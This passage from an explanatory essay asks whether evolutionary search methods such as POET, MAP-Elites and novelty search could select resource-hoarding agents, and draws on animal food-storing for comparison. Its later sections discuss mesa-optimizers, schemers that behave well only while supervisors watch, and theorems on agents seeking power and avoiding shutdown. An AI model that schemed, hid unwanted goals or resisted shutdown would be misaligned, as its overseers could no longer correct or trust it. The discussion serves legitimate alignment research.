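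Elites in different cells may still be closely related, because an offspring often lands in a different cell from its parent. A solution for one cell can therefore descend from elites in several others. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites are likely to be concentrated in one part of genome space, because high performers have much in common even when they behave differently. If fetching keys helped both fast and slow agents, the behavior could spread through most of the grid even if no descriptor measured keys.

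### POET

Novelty search and MAP-Elites normally work in environments that people have designed. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generates the environments as well. POET maintains a list of pairs, each with an environment and an agent learning to cope with it. In the published experiments the agents were two-legged walkers and the environments were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The list began with flat ground and a walker with random network weights.

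As it runs, POET improves each agent in its own environment, creates new environments, and tries agents in one another's environments.

To improve an agent, POET uses an algorithm called evolution strategies. In the walking experiments it made 512 slightly altered versions of the agent's weights $\theta$ and ran each version on the course. It then moved the weights toward the alterations that had scored well:

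$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of versions, $\epsilon_i$ is the random direction of the $i$-th alteration, $\sigma$ sets the size of the alterations, $E$ is the score on the course, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move. POET uses the altered versions only to find a better direction and does not keep them.

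POET makes new courses by randomly changing settings of existing ones, such as the maximum gap width. A course could be used this way once its walker scored at least 200, which generally meant that the walker could reach the end. Each new course starts with a clone of the agent from its parent course. POET then applies a minimal criterion to reject courses that are too hard or too easy, and Wang and colleagues required the cloned agent to score between 50 and 300. POET ranks the remaining courses by how much their settings differ from those of earlier courses, looks for the best available agent for each one, and checks the minimal criterion again before admitting the course. When the list is full, POET removes the oldest course-agent pairs, however well the agents perform.

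The third process is transfer. At regular intervals, POET tests every agent on every other agent's course, both unchanged and after one step of improvement on that course. A copy of the best of these agents then replaces the course's current agent, but only if it scores strictly higher.

Transfer can carry a skill into an environment that never required it. In one run, the walker on flat ground moved in a crouch. At iteration 400, the flat course gave rise to one with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations, that copy learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, a copy of the jumping walker replaced the original on the flat course, and with further practice there it scored 349. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off and gave the crouching walker the same amount of training, it scored only 309.

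In three runs, each with about 19,000 opportunities for transfer, POET replaced a course's agent with one from another course about half the time. When Wang and colleagues disabled transfer in three further runs, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

In POET an agent inherits network weights, and a new course inherits the settings of its parent course. An agent keeps its place by outscoring visitors on its own course, and copying costs it nothing. The walker's reward at each step was

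$$r = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if it falls} \\ 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta h - 0.00035\,\tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance moved forward, $\Delta h$ is the change in the angle of its body and $\tau$ is the force its motors apply. The last term makes effort slightly costly, but a walker cannot store energy or anything else, and the courses contain nothing to pick up. These experiments therefore meet the conditions for a non-acquisitive search without testing whether one can produce acquisitive agents. POET's walkers would have had no way to show such a tendency.

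### What Enhanced POET changed

The first version of POET measured how different two courses were by comparing their settings. This works only if someone has described each environment with a list of meaningful numbers. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compares how agents perform. The program runs all current and archived agents on a course, limits extremely high and low scores, and converts the scores into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. A course counts as novel if the agents rank differently on it than on earlier courses. A walker that always keeps one leg raised wastes energy and ranks last on flat ground, but it may rank first where there are tall stumps.

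Enhanced POET also made it harder for an agent from one course to replace the current agent on another. Wang and colleagues had found that chance variation in scores let some agents replace better ones. Under the new rule, an agent had to beat the highest of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step on the new course. POET then created and solved equally varied and difficult courses with about 80% of the computation it had needed under the old rule.

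The enhanced version of POET also used a second kind of neural network to draw the terrain, which allowed shapes that the original list of obstacles could not describe. Wang and colleagues added a way to check whether the system kept producing worthwhile problems. They counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that POET later solved. This count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations with the original version but was still rising at 60,000 with the enhanced one.

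The agents were still walkers with nothing to collect, and they tended to be specialists. When Wang and colleagues tested agents on the first 80 courses that one run had created and solved, agents from very different courses did well on different courses. POET generates many environments but requires each agent to succeed in only one at a time, so it is risky to assume that a wide range of environments produces agents with general tendencies.

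### Ways for acquisitiveness to enter

A task score can favour gathering even if it doesn't measure resources, as when agents need keys to open doors. A search that scored robots by how many hours they operate would likewise favour those that store spare fuel. Such effects are easy to overlook. Lehman et al. report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution experiments often reveal that researchers asked for something far different from what they thought.

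A behaviour descriptor can preserve acquisitive agents more directly. If a MAP-Elites grid has a dimension for keys held, it will keep the best agent found among those that hold many keys, even if the keys are useless. Mouret and Clune similarly suggest aggressiveness of play as a descriptor for chess programs. A grid with that dimension would keep the best of the very aggressive programs even if milder ones won more games. However, a search that uses keys held as a descriptor no longer counts as non-acquisitive, because its rule for keeping agents now refers to resources.

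Given the same measurement, novelty search would instead reward any unusual number of keys, including zero if most agents held several. But an agent cannot hold fewer than zero keys, so once agents have tried all the small numbers, only larger ones are new. The search would then push holdings upward as long as the maze supplied more keys, whether or not the agents valued keys.

Generated environments are a third way that acquisitive policies could be selected. A version of POET could vary how many keys a maze contains and how far they are from the doors. One maze might have all its keys near the entrance and one door at the far end. Its offspring might have two distant doors, and a later descendant ten. The agent in each new maze would start as a copy of one that had learned to stock up on keys in a slightly easier maze. The minimal criterion would block sudden jumps in difficulty, so the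 number of keys worth carrying could grow gradually without anyone planning it.

POET can select acquisitive policies only if the designer gives the environments something to stock up on. The original POET could vary only stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, so no sequence of mutations would have produced an object to collect, such as a key. The more freely a generator can change objects and rules, the harder it is to tell in advance whether it will create environments where stockpiling helps. Wang and colleagues left for future work a version of POET that evolves a reward function along with each environment, in which a reward for holding things could arise by mutation.

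### Indirect selection for evolvability

A search can also favour a trait because of how the trait affects an agent's descendants. The best-studied case is evolvability, which *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) defines as an organism's capacity to generate heritable variation in its phenotype (its observable form and behaviour). The paper's experiments show how such a trait can spread without being scored.

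They began with a simple simulation in which every organism had a position on a grid, its niche, and a probability that its offspring would move to a neighbouring niche. That probability was its evolvability, and it changed slowly by mutation. Organisms reproduced at random. After 3,000 generations the population's average evolvability had not risen significantly. But organisms far from the starting niche were more evolvable than those near it, because lineages with a high chance of moving had travelled farther. Someone who averaged over niches instead of organisms would have wrongly concluded that the population had become more evolvable.

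In a second simulation the population could grow. Each organism left two offspring, and each niche held a limited number of organisms. When a niche was full, the program chose at random which ones stayed. Organisms that moved readily were more likely to reach empty niches, where their descendants had room to multiply. This time evolvability rose across the whole population, even though no organism could reliably outcompete another. Lehman and Stanley would expect no rise if all the niches had been full at the start.

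That caveat matters for artificial searches, because a robot in a closed maze soon runs out of new places to go. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, therefore tested what happens after a search has filled the available space. Their three test problems were a simple mathematical one, a robot in a maze, and a robot arm that could push a ball. To measure a policy's evolvability, they generated thousands of mutated offspring, which played no part in the search, and recorded what fraction of the possible outcomes these offspring reached and how evenly they were spread across those outcomes.

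Over 1,000 generations, novelty search produced policies with high evolvability and kept it high after the population had reached the limits of the space. Searches that scored policies against a fixed goal or chose survivors at random did worse. A search that rewarded only distance beyond the area already explored also did worse. Once its policies reached the edge of the space, it favoured those whose offspring stayed there.

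Evolvability rises because the archive and population keep changing. When many policies have recently finished in one corner of the maze, that corner becomes less novel and other areas become relatively more so, even if the search visited them long ago. This favours policies whose offspring can quickly move elsewhere. To test this explanation, Doncieux and colleagues restarted the search with a random population and stopped updating the set of behaviours used to calculate novelty. Evolvability stayed low in those runs but soon recovered in runs that kept updating the set.

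Novelty search does not always produce higher evolvability than searching for a goal. Doncieux and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which it produced lower evolvability, and suggest that in walking tasks or narrow corridors most mutated offspring fail before they reach anywhere new. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) adds that novelty search greedily picks the most different individuals in each generation without considering their evolvability, which might reduce diversity in the long run.

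Evolvability could favour surplus gathering if spare resources gave an agent's offspring more options. Suppose ten rooms lie in a row, with a locked door between each pair and all the keys in the first room. One parent takes two keys and stops in the third room. Another takes nine and stops in the same room with seven left over. Measured by final position, the two parents behave identically. But the second parent's offspring can reach any of the ten rooms if a mutation changes how far they travel, while the first parent's can reach only three unless a mutation also makes them take more keys. Novelty search would tend to give the second parent more successful descendants. In Price equation terms, surplus keys would covary with the number of copies over several generations, even if not in the first.

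This is a conjecture. Doncieux and colleagues' robots had no objects to collect, and a search has other ways to make offspring more varied. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) found two such ways in self-copying computer programs. Some populations evolved genomes in which mutations readily led back to forms that had suited earlier environments. Higher mutation rates helped programs adapt to entirely new environments. Neither requires gathering. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria that were forced to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence that mutated easily and worked like a switch.

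It is also hard to predict when evolvability will increase. *The variability of evolvability* found that whether and how evolvability evolved varied across fitness landscapes, so the selection regime alone did not determine the outcome. We therefore cannot conclude that a search will favour surplus keys just because it rewards novelty.

### A worked example

The three algorithms can treat the same acquisitive policy very differently. Suppose that in environment A every key is useful, while in environment B one key is enough and fetching more wastes time. Three policies get the following invented scores:

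| Policy | A | B | Average if 20% of environments are A | Average if 50% are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every key | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Takes one key | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.725 |
| Takes extra keys only when useful | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.925 |

Consider first a search that has found only the policy that takes every key, the collector, and the policy that takes one. If a fraction $p$ of the environments are A, their average scores are

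$$0.9p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 + 0.1p \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5p + 0.95(1-p) = 0.95 - 0.45p$$

The collector wins when $0.55p > 0.15$, that is, when A makes up more than about 27% of the environments. It can win even if it does worse than its rival in most environments, because failing to gather in A hurts performance much more than gathering needlessly in B.

POET keeps the collector in A and the one-key policy in B, however many environments of each kind there are, because it does not calculate this average. Enhanced POET would also count A and B as very different, since the two policies rank in opposite orders in them, so it would tend to admit both.

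When MAP-Elites scores policies on their average, the descriptor determines whether the collector and the one-key policy both survive. If the descriptor measures keys held, they go into different cells and both survive at any value of $p$. If it measures something else and puts them in the same cell, only the one with the higher average survives. Novelty search ignores the scores and would favour whichever policy behaved more unusually at the time, though it might later drop that policy from the population.

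The selective policy takes extra keys only when they are useful. It never scores below either of the other two policies, and it beats the collector by an average of $0.15(1-p)$. A search that ranks all policies by their average score should therefore eliminate the collector once the selective policy appears. The collector can survive if the selective policy never appears, perhaps because it would need a rare combination of mutations, or because agents must gather their keys before they can tell A from B. The collector may also survive if B is rare. When A makes up 95% of the environments, the selective policy's advantage is only 0.0075, which random variation in scores could easily hide.

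In MAP-Elites, using the average number of keys taken as a descriptor can keep the selective policy from replacing the collector, but only if the cells are small enough to separate the two. Suppose one cell covers averages from eight to ten keys. The collector always takes ten keys, while the selective policy takes ten in A and one in B. If half the environments are A, the selective policy averages 5.5 keys and goes into a different cell. If 90% are A, it averages 9.1, so it goes into the collector's cell and replaces the collector.

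POET also protects the collector because a visiting policy must score strictly higher than the incumbent to replace it. The selective policy ties with the collector in A, where both score 0.9, and with the one-key policy in B. If these ties are exact, the collector would stay in A and the one-key policy in B, although the selective policy has a better average than either. Under the strict rule in Mouret and Clune's pseudocode, MAP-Elites would also keep the collector if it shared a cell with the selective policy and the program tested them only in A. But according to a comment beside that rule, a tie also replaces the occupant, in which case the selective policy would replace the collector.

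Scores are rarely exactly equal. If both policies' scores in A vary randomly around 0.9, the visitor wins a single comparison about half the time. Under Enhanced POET's rule, the visitor must beat the best of five earlier scores, which it would do about one time in six, and then pass a second test. The stricter rule therefore makes a collector less likely to be replaced by an equally good but more selective policy.

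The difference would show in a maze whose first half resembled A and whose second half resembled B. If the score were the average of the two halves, the selective policy would score 0.925, the collector 0.85 and the one-key policy 0.725. Once POET had found the selective policy, it would assign that policy to the new maze. Wang and colleagues suggest combining environments in a similar way to encourage more general skills.

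Even then, the collector could remain in A until POET removed A as one of its oldest environments, and it could last longer if POET had generated similar mazes from A. Further training in A would not make the collector selective, because every key there is useful. Its tendency to gather surplus keys would show only if someone ran it in B.

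## When selection produces an internal goal rather than a habit

A policy that takes every key it sees may follow a rule that turns the agent toward any key in view, or it may compare possible routes and choose the one that yields the most keys. POET and MAP-Elites would treat these two policies alike, because both algorithms measure only what an agent does. Hubinger and colleagues offer a theory of when training produces the second kind of policy, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and what goal it will pursue. They mainly had neural network training in mind, but much of their argument covers any search that improves candidates by small steps, including genetic algorithms. The argument is theoretical, because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

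### Dividing the work between the search and the policy

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. Succeeding reliably at a task takes a minimum number of bits. The outer search can supply them in advance by tuning the policy, or the policy can supply them while it runs by comparing possible actions. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few fixed rules, so tuning is enough. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, and the best programs look ahead through possible moves as they play.

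A simple model describes how the work might divide. There are $N$ environments, each of which needs a completely different policy, and the outer search has $P$ bits to spend. Let $x$ be the number of bits the policy supplies through its own search in each environment, and let $f(x)$ be the number it takes to build a policy that can search that well. The outer search spends the rest on tuning, which it has to spread over all $N$ environments. The best division is then

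$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $P = 10{,}000$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, the best policy for 10 environments supplies 5 bits of its own. Each environment then gets 1,002.5 bits in total, hardly more than the 1,000 it would get from tuning alone. With 100 environments, the best policy supplies 50 bits, and each environment gets 125 instead of 100. With 1,000, the outer search does best to put all its bits into the policy's ability to search, which gives each environment 100 bits instead of 10. The outer search has to produce that ability only once, and the policy can then use it in every environment.

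The model assumes that every environment needs a completely different policy, which may not hold for key-gatherers. "Walk to the nearest key" works in almost any maze, so a thousand mazes might count as only a few environments in the model. POET also trains each agent in one environment at a time, which keeps $N$ small for any single agent however many environments the program generates. A search that averages each agent's score over many mazes with little in common is more likely to produce a planner.

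Pressure for a compact policy also favours planners. A method for finding a path through any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a search with a strong enough preference for short programs might find a general maze-solver even if it trained on only one maze. Limiting a network's size creates some of this pressure because a small network has no room for long lists, although it can also be too small to hold a planner. Limits on running time favour tuned rules instead, because following a rule is faster than comparing plans.

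The search must also be able to reach a planner by small improvements. A planner may not raise the score until much of it is in place, and a search that keeps only improvements will discard the early versions. Novelty search and MAP-Elites might do better, because they can keep a half-built planner just for behaving unusually.

### Goals that go with a high score

A planner needs a goal, and the outer search affects that goal only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as

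$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

$O_{\text{base}}$ is the score, such as the number of doors opened, and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the goal inside the policy. A policy with weights $\theta$ selects the behaviour $\pi_\theta$ that best satisfies $O_{\text{mesa}}$, and the search selects the weights whose behaviour scores highest on $O_{\text{base}}$. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training therefore receive the same score.

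A proxy goal can be correlated with a high score for different causal reasons. If pursuing the goal directly raises the score, Hubinger and colleagues call the policy side-effect aligned. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A policy is instrumentally aligned if raising the score serves its goal. A robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, for example, cleans floors to do so. Goal and score can also rise together because both depend on something else. An agent that tends to visit new rooms will come across both keys and doors.

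An acquisitive goal can be side-effect aligned or instrumentally aligned, depending on exactly what the agent wants. Suppose one agent wants to pick up keys, and doors open by themselves for any agent that passes with a key. Picking up keys then leads to open doors, so this agent is side-effect aligned. Another agent wants to hold as many keys as possible. Every door uses up a key, so this agent will open a door only if it expects to find at least two keys behind it. It opens doors to get keys, so it is instrumentally aligned. In mazes where most rooms contain several keys, it opens nearly every door and scores well. But it leaves a door shut if the room behind it is empty, and a search that counts opened doors will select against it to that extent.

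Some policies score well because they hold false beliefs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Similarly, an agent that wants to hold keys might use them up opening doors if it believes that keys crumble after a minute. It would start hoarding keys once it learned that they last.

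### When wanting open doors is enough

If an agent values only open doors and can work out how many keys it needs, also liking keys would not raise its score. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search may still favour proxies because a proxy stores the result of a calculation the outer search has already done. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes that reasoning unnecessary. Similarly, an agent that likes keys would not have to work out what they are for, which would leave more of its network free for finding good routes.

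An agent with a goal of opening doors might misjudge how many keys it needs in one maze out of ten and lose one door each time, an average loss of 0.1 doors per maze. An agent that likes keys might never run short, but spend so much time on surplus keys that it loses one door in every twenty mazes, an average of 0.05. The search would then favour the agent that likes keys, even though it gathers too many in every maze. If further selection reduced the door-opening agent's misjudgements to one maze in fifty, its average loss would fall to 0.02 and the search would favour it instead.

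The proxy also has to keep leading to a high score across environments, and it helps if the score itself is hard for the agent to represent. Human evolution is an extreme case, because early humans could see and taste food but could not observe DNA, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an innate model of DNA. In a search that counts opened doors, however, the agent can see a door as easily as a key. "Open doors" is then about as simple a goal as "collect keys", so this part of the case for proxies is weak.

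The case for an acquisitive goal is much stronger in novelty search. An agent's novelty score depends on an archive that the agent never sees, so it cannot aim at the score itself, and any goal it has must be a proxy. Most proxies would soon fail as places lost their novelty, but gathering the means to open more rooms might remain useful for longer.

### Choosing among goals that fit equally well

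To illustrate how hard it is to tell goals apart, Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the score depends only on whether it is lit. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The timing of the reward distinguishes the two goals, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press. An agent that learns from rewards as they arrive could use that timing, but an outer search that uses only the total at the end of each agent's life cannot.

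The properties of the search then determine which goal it finds. A search biased towards simple policies will often favour a proxy goal, because many wrong goals fit the training and at least some of them are likely to be simpler than the right one.

Proxies are also easier to discover, because a search that works by small steps tends to develop abilities that are useful on their own before abilities that depend on others. An agent that pursues keys must predict which actions lead to keys, and to pursue doors by way of keys it must also understand how keys lead to doors. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect such agents to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps to come closer to the intended goal later. However, the same reasoning favours habits over goals of any kind, because an agent can turn toward a visible key without predicting anything.

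The starting point matters most when the search begins with a language model instead of random weights. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that early training on human writing makes human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness more likely to shape an AI's motivations, and lists this as one difference from natural selection. It also acknowledges that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Because human writing describes greed as well as honesty, starting from a language model could also make an acquisitive goal easier for the search to find.

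Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more confident that language models will avoid such mistakes. He accepts that a simple agent can come to value keys and neglect the chests they open, but thinks this is unlikely in a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. When he proposed hoarding keys to GPT-4o, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewarded opening chests. This is weak evidence about the model's motivations, since GPT-4o only had to describe a good strategy, not play the game.

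### Which motivations gain influence

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) is causal. A follow-up by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates it as a causal graph of what an AI's actions can bring about. One possible effect is that the cognitive pattern behind an action (roughly, a part of the AI's thinking that drives its choices) influences what the AI does after training. The model predicts that a pattern is more likely to have this influence the more its actions in training help bring it about.

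Very different motivations can meet this condition. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. A schemer wants influence after training in order to pursue some long-term goal, which could be almost anything. A kludge is a collection of goals that the AI values for their own sake and that happened to correlate with being selected.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all gather keys in training if doing so raised the score. In a maze where keys no longer count and the agents know it, the fitness-seeker would ignore the keys, and the schemer would take them only if they served its long-term goal. A kludge that included a liking for keys would keep collecting them. A maze agent sees walls, keys and doors, and has no way to know that a program is scoring and copying it, so it could hardly be a fitness-seeker or a schemer. Any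 acquisitive drive that selection might install in it would therefore be part of a kludge.

Agents built on language models may know a good deal about how people train them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this knowledge could strengthen an unwanted goal. A policy with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goal that motivated the behaviour. In the maze, a liking for keys spreads because collecting keys raises the score, but through this mechanism a goal that calls for seizing resources could spread without the agent ever having seized any.

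This possibility limits what behavioural tests can establish. *From personas to intentions* warns that training might improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its motivations, and calls for evidence that distinguishes between rival explanations of the model's behaviour.

The follow-up also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out important influences. According to the follow-up, an AI's own reflection and deliberation may change its motivations and might even be their main cause. Cultural processes will probably matter too, it says, once AIs have better memory and communicate more effectively with one another. These omissions matter little for a fixed network in a maze, but they could be serious for long-lived language-model agents. The follow-up supports the model with examples of human motives, such as curiosity and status-seeking. These examples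 make the model plausible but don't test its predictions about AI.

### Theorems about power-seeking

Mathematical work on power-seeking concerns the proportion of possible goals that would lead an agent to seek power. If nearly all of them would, a search might be likely to find such a goal regardless of what it selected for.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can die immediately by meeting a ghost, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit has it in the other four, so a Pac-Man who picks the most valuable outcome stays alive twice as often as he dies.

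The general theorem applies to retargetable decision procedures, meaning that swapping the values of outcomes can redirect them from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every assignment of values that leads to the smaller set has $n$ rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and no two assignments share any of these rearrangements, then at least $n$ times as many assignments lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli count staying alive and keeping options open as seeking power because both keep more outcomes reachable.

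Turner and Tadepalli also apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with keys, swords and other items. The learning algorithm receives a fixed reward for each kind of item the agent holds at the end. An algorithm too weak to find a way out of the first room stays there whatever the items are worth. One that can explore three more rooms might still stay, but only if keys are worth more than swords, and swapping those two values would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

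The theorem counts many possible assignments of value, whereas the engineers of the maze search have chosen one, so it implies less about their search than its title might suggest. It also doesn't require an agent to have a goal. A procedure that picks an outcome at random qualifies as retargetable, and it usually picks from the larger set because that set is larger. Turner and Tadepalli think advanced training may give agents internal goals that depend on the reward, but they label this speculation.

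Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account. They assume that the agent has learned a goal drawn at random from all the goals that would make its behaviour in training optimal. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it cannot reach any state it met in training.

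The proof relies on the fact that the agent can collect the value of shutting down only once, while it can return to some other states and collect their value repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, then it must assign shutdown a higher value than any of those states. Now swap the value of shutdown with the value of one of them. The agent can collect the higher value again and again by staying on, so shutdown is no longer best. Neither state occurred in training, so the altered goal fits the training just as well. If there are $n$ suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ altered versions that do not, and at least

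$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the goals favour staying on. With nine such states, that is 90 per cent.

This result is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without gathering anything. It also assumes the agent's goal is chosen at random, which ignores how simple each goal is, how easily the search finds it and where the search starts. These factors decide between goals that fit equally well. An agent that has learned to value open doors will probably value them in an unfamiliar maze too, rather than value its new surroundings at random. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax or examine.

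Thorstad makes a similar objection to the original theorem of Turner and colleagues (2021), on which both papers build. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little from what it would do if someone rearranged them. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have had the opposite preference. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the theorem's count, most goals would favour entering Dreamland, so designers could avoid the danger by offering it. A sophisticated agent might instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

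The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studies an imaginary agent called Sia, whose desires are random. He shows that if Sia can commit to a complete plan for every contingency, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. More of the available plans involve seeking power, which gives her some bias towards it. But those plans also leave more to chance, which biases her against them, and Gallow does not know which bias is stronger in a given decision.

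In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim. By his definition, one option gives an agent more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. An agent with a randomly chosen goal is then more likely to choose the more powerful option. If that option adds possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and may even accept some risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might come close to having this effect.

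Fetching a key in a timed maze often does not count as gaining power in this sense. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and the nearest key is three steps away. If it fetches the key, it can open another door but can no longer reach the far corner in time. Each choice rules out something the other allows, so this notion of power does not rank them. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options. He thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

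### Planning to acquire and having a drive to acquire

These results help explain why agents with many goals might gather resources as a means, but they do not describe how selection could make an agent value resources for their own sake. Thorstad adds that an agent may decline to gather resources even when doing so would help, because it has other goals. He notes that money would serve many of his purposes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

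An agent that gathers by planning can start to pursue something that played no part in its selection. If the doors in a new maze open for coins, an agent whose goal is to open doors will look for coins as soon as it learns this, even if none of its ancestors encountered one. A drive to gather keys, by contrast, can develop only if earlier agents encountered keys and those inclined to gather them tended to score well.

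Giving an agent a large stock of keys will not always show whether it values keys for themselves or only for opening doors. Even if it wants them only for opening doors, it may keep gathering keys because it expects to need more later. If its goal is to open as many doors as possible in all future mazes, it might stockpile keys without limit.

Selection could also turn something an agent pursues as a means into something it values for its own sake. If an agent works out in nearly every maze that it should get keys, a mutation that makes it value keys directly would let it skip that reasoning without lowering its score. Its descendants might then lose the ability to work out what keys are for, since their scores would no longer depend on it.

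A drive can also be limited. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such preferences to human hunger, which selection made strong but people can now satisfy with fairly few resources. Redwood Research considers unintended preferences of this kind dangerous if the AI's best way to satisfy them is to get around its developers' control, but not inherently dangerous. An agent that evolved to gather keys might similarly be content with a few. But if no maze in training contained more than ten keys, an agent that stops at ten would have earned the same score as one that never stops.

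## Evidence from animals and simulated ecosystems

Natural selection gave animals hunger, which usually stops once they have eaten enough. Storing food can go much further. *Food Storing in the Paridae* (Sherry, 1989), a review of research on tits and chickadees, cites an estimate that Siberian and willow tits near Murmansk hide about twice as much food as they eat on the spot, or some 15 kilograms per bird each year. Biologists have worked out when such gathering benefits an animal and when it should stop. Programmers have since let simulated animals evolve under rules that the programmers can change.

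### When storing food repays its cost

Many birds and rodents scatter-hoard, hiding food in many small places and leaving it unguarded. Other animals steal much of it. According to Sherry, marsh tits can lose a fifth or more of their stores per day, mostly to rodents at night. An animal that stored nothing could live off its neighbours' stores, so it is not obvious how hoarding could evolve.

Malte Andersson and John Krebs addressed this problem with game theory in 1978, in a paper that Brodin (2010), in *The history of scatter hoarding studies*, treats as the start of modern research on the subject. They concluded that hoarders must be more likely than other animals to find their own stores, and must recover enough to repay the cost of storing. In a simplified form, let $u$ be the value of a seed eaten now, $c$ the cost of hiding it, $v$ its value in winter and $q$ the chance that the owner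 recovers it. Storing the seed pays if

$$q\,v > u + c$$

Food that the animal steals from others does not appear here, because it can steal whether or not it stores anything itself.

The chance of recovery depends on the competition. In a model of mice that store beech seeds, Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021), in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*, give the share of a store that a surviving owner recovers as

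$$q = \frac{a}{L + a + p\,(n-1)}$$

where $a$ is the rate at which the owner finds its seeds, $p$ is the rate for each of the other $n-1$ mice, and $L$ covers losses to decay and other species. Most rodent studies found owners only two to four times more likely than other individuals to recover a store. With $a = 3$, $p = 1$, $L = 15$ and 18 mice, the owner gets back 3/35 of its seeds, or about 9 per cent. Even if hiding a seed cost nothing, the seed would need to be worth almost 12 times as much in winter as in autumn. Without any advantage for the owner, it would need to be worth 33 times as much.

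Birds seem to gain their advantage through memory. Sherry and other researchers located seeds that marsh tits had hidden and placed more seeds 10 and 100 centimetres away, in spots as similar as possible. The birds' own seeds disappeared after an average of 7.7 daylight hours, while the others lasted 13.5 and 20.4 hours. Thieves had no reason to prefer the birds' own seeds, so the difference suggests that the birds were returning to the exact places where they had hidden them.

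Storing food also becomes worthwhile when eating more now would achieve little. Beech trees mast, meaning that they produce heavy crops together in some years and few seeds in the years between. Zwolak and colleagues assume that a mouse's number of offspring levels off as it eats more. If $h$ seeds give it half the maximum number of offspring, the next $h$ seeds add only another sixth of the maximum. A well-fed mouse therefore gives up little by hiding its next seed in a year of heavy crops. Few rivals also survive the lean years to steal that seed. Both effects favoured hoarding in the model, especially when heavy crops were far apart.

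Later models also weakened the requirement for an owner's advantage. In one, stores are a common resource, and hoarders make up for thefts by stealing from one another. Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, found that hoarders could spread without memory or any other special way of finding their stores if winters were very severe. In all these models, though, hoarding has to benefit the hoarders later, and extra food has no value in itself.

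### Where gathering stops

In the model of Zwolak and colleagues, mice eat up to a certain number of seeds in autumn and store the rest. This rule limits how much they eat but not how much they store. A limit on one behaviour, such as eating, is therefore poor evidence that an animal will stop gathering altogether.

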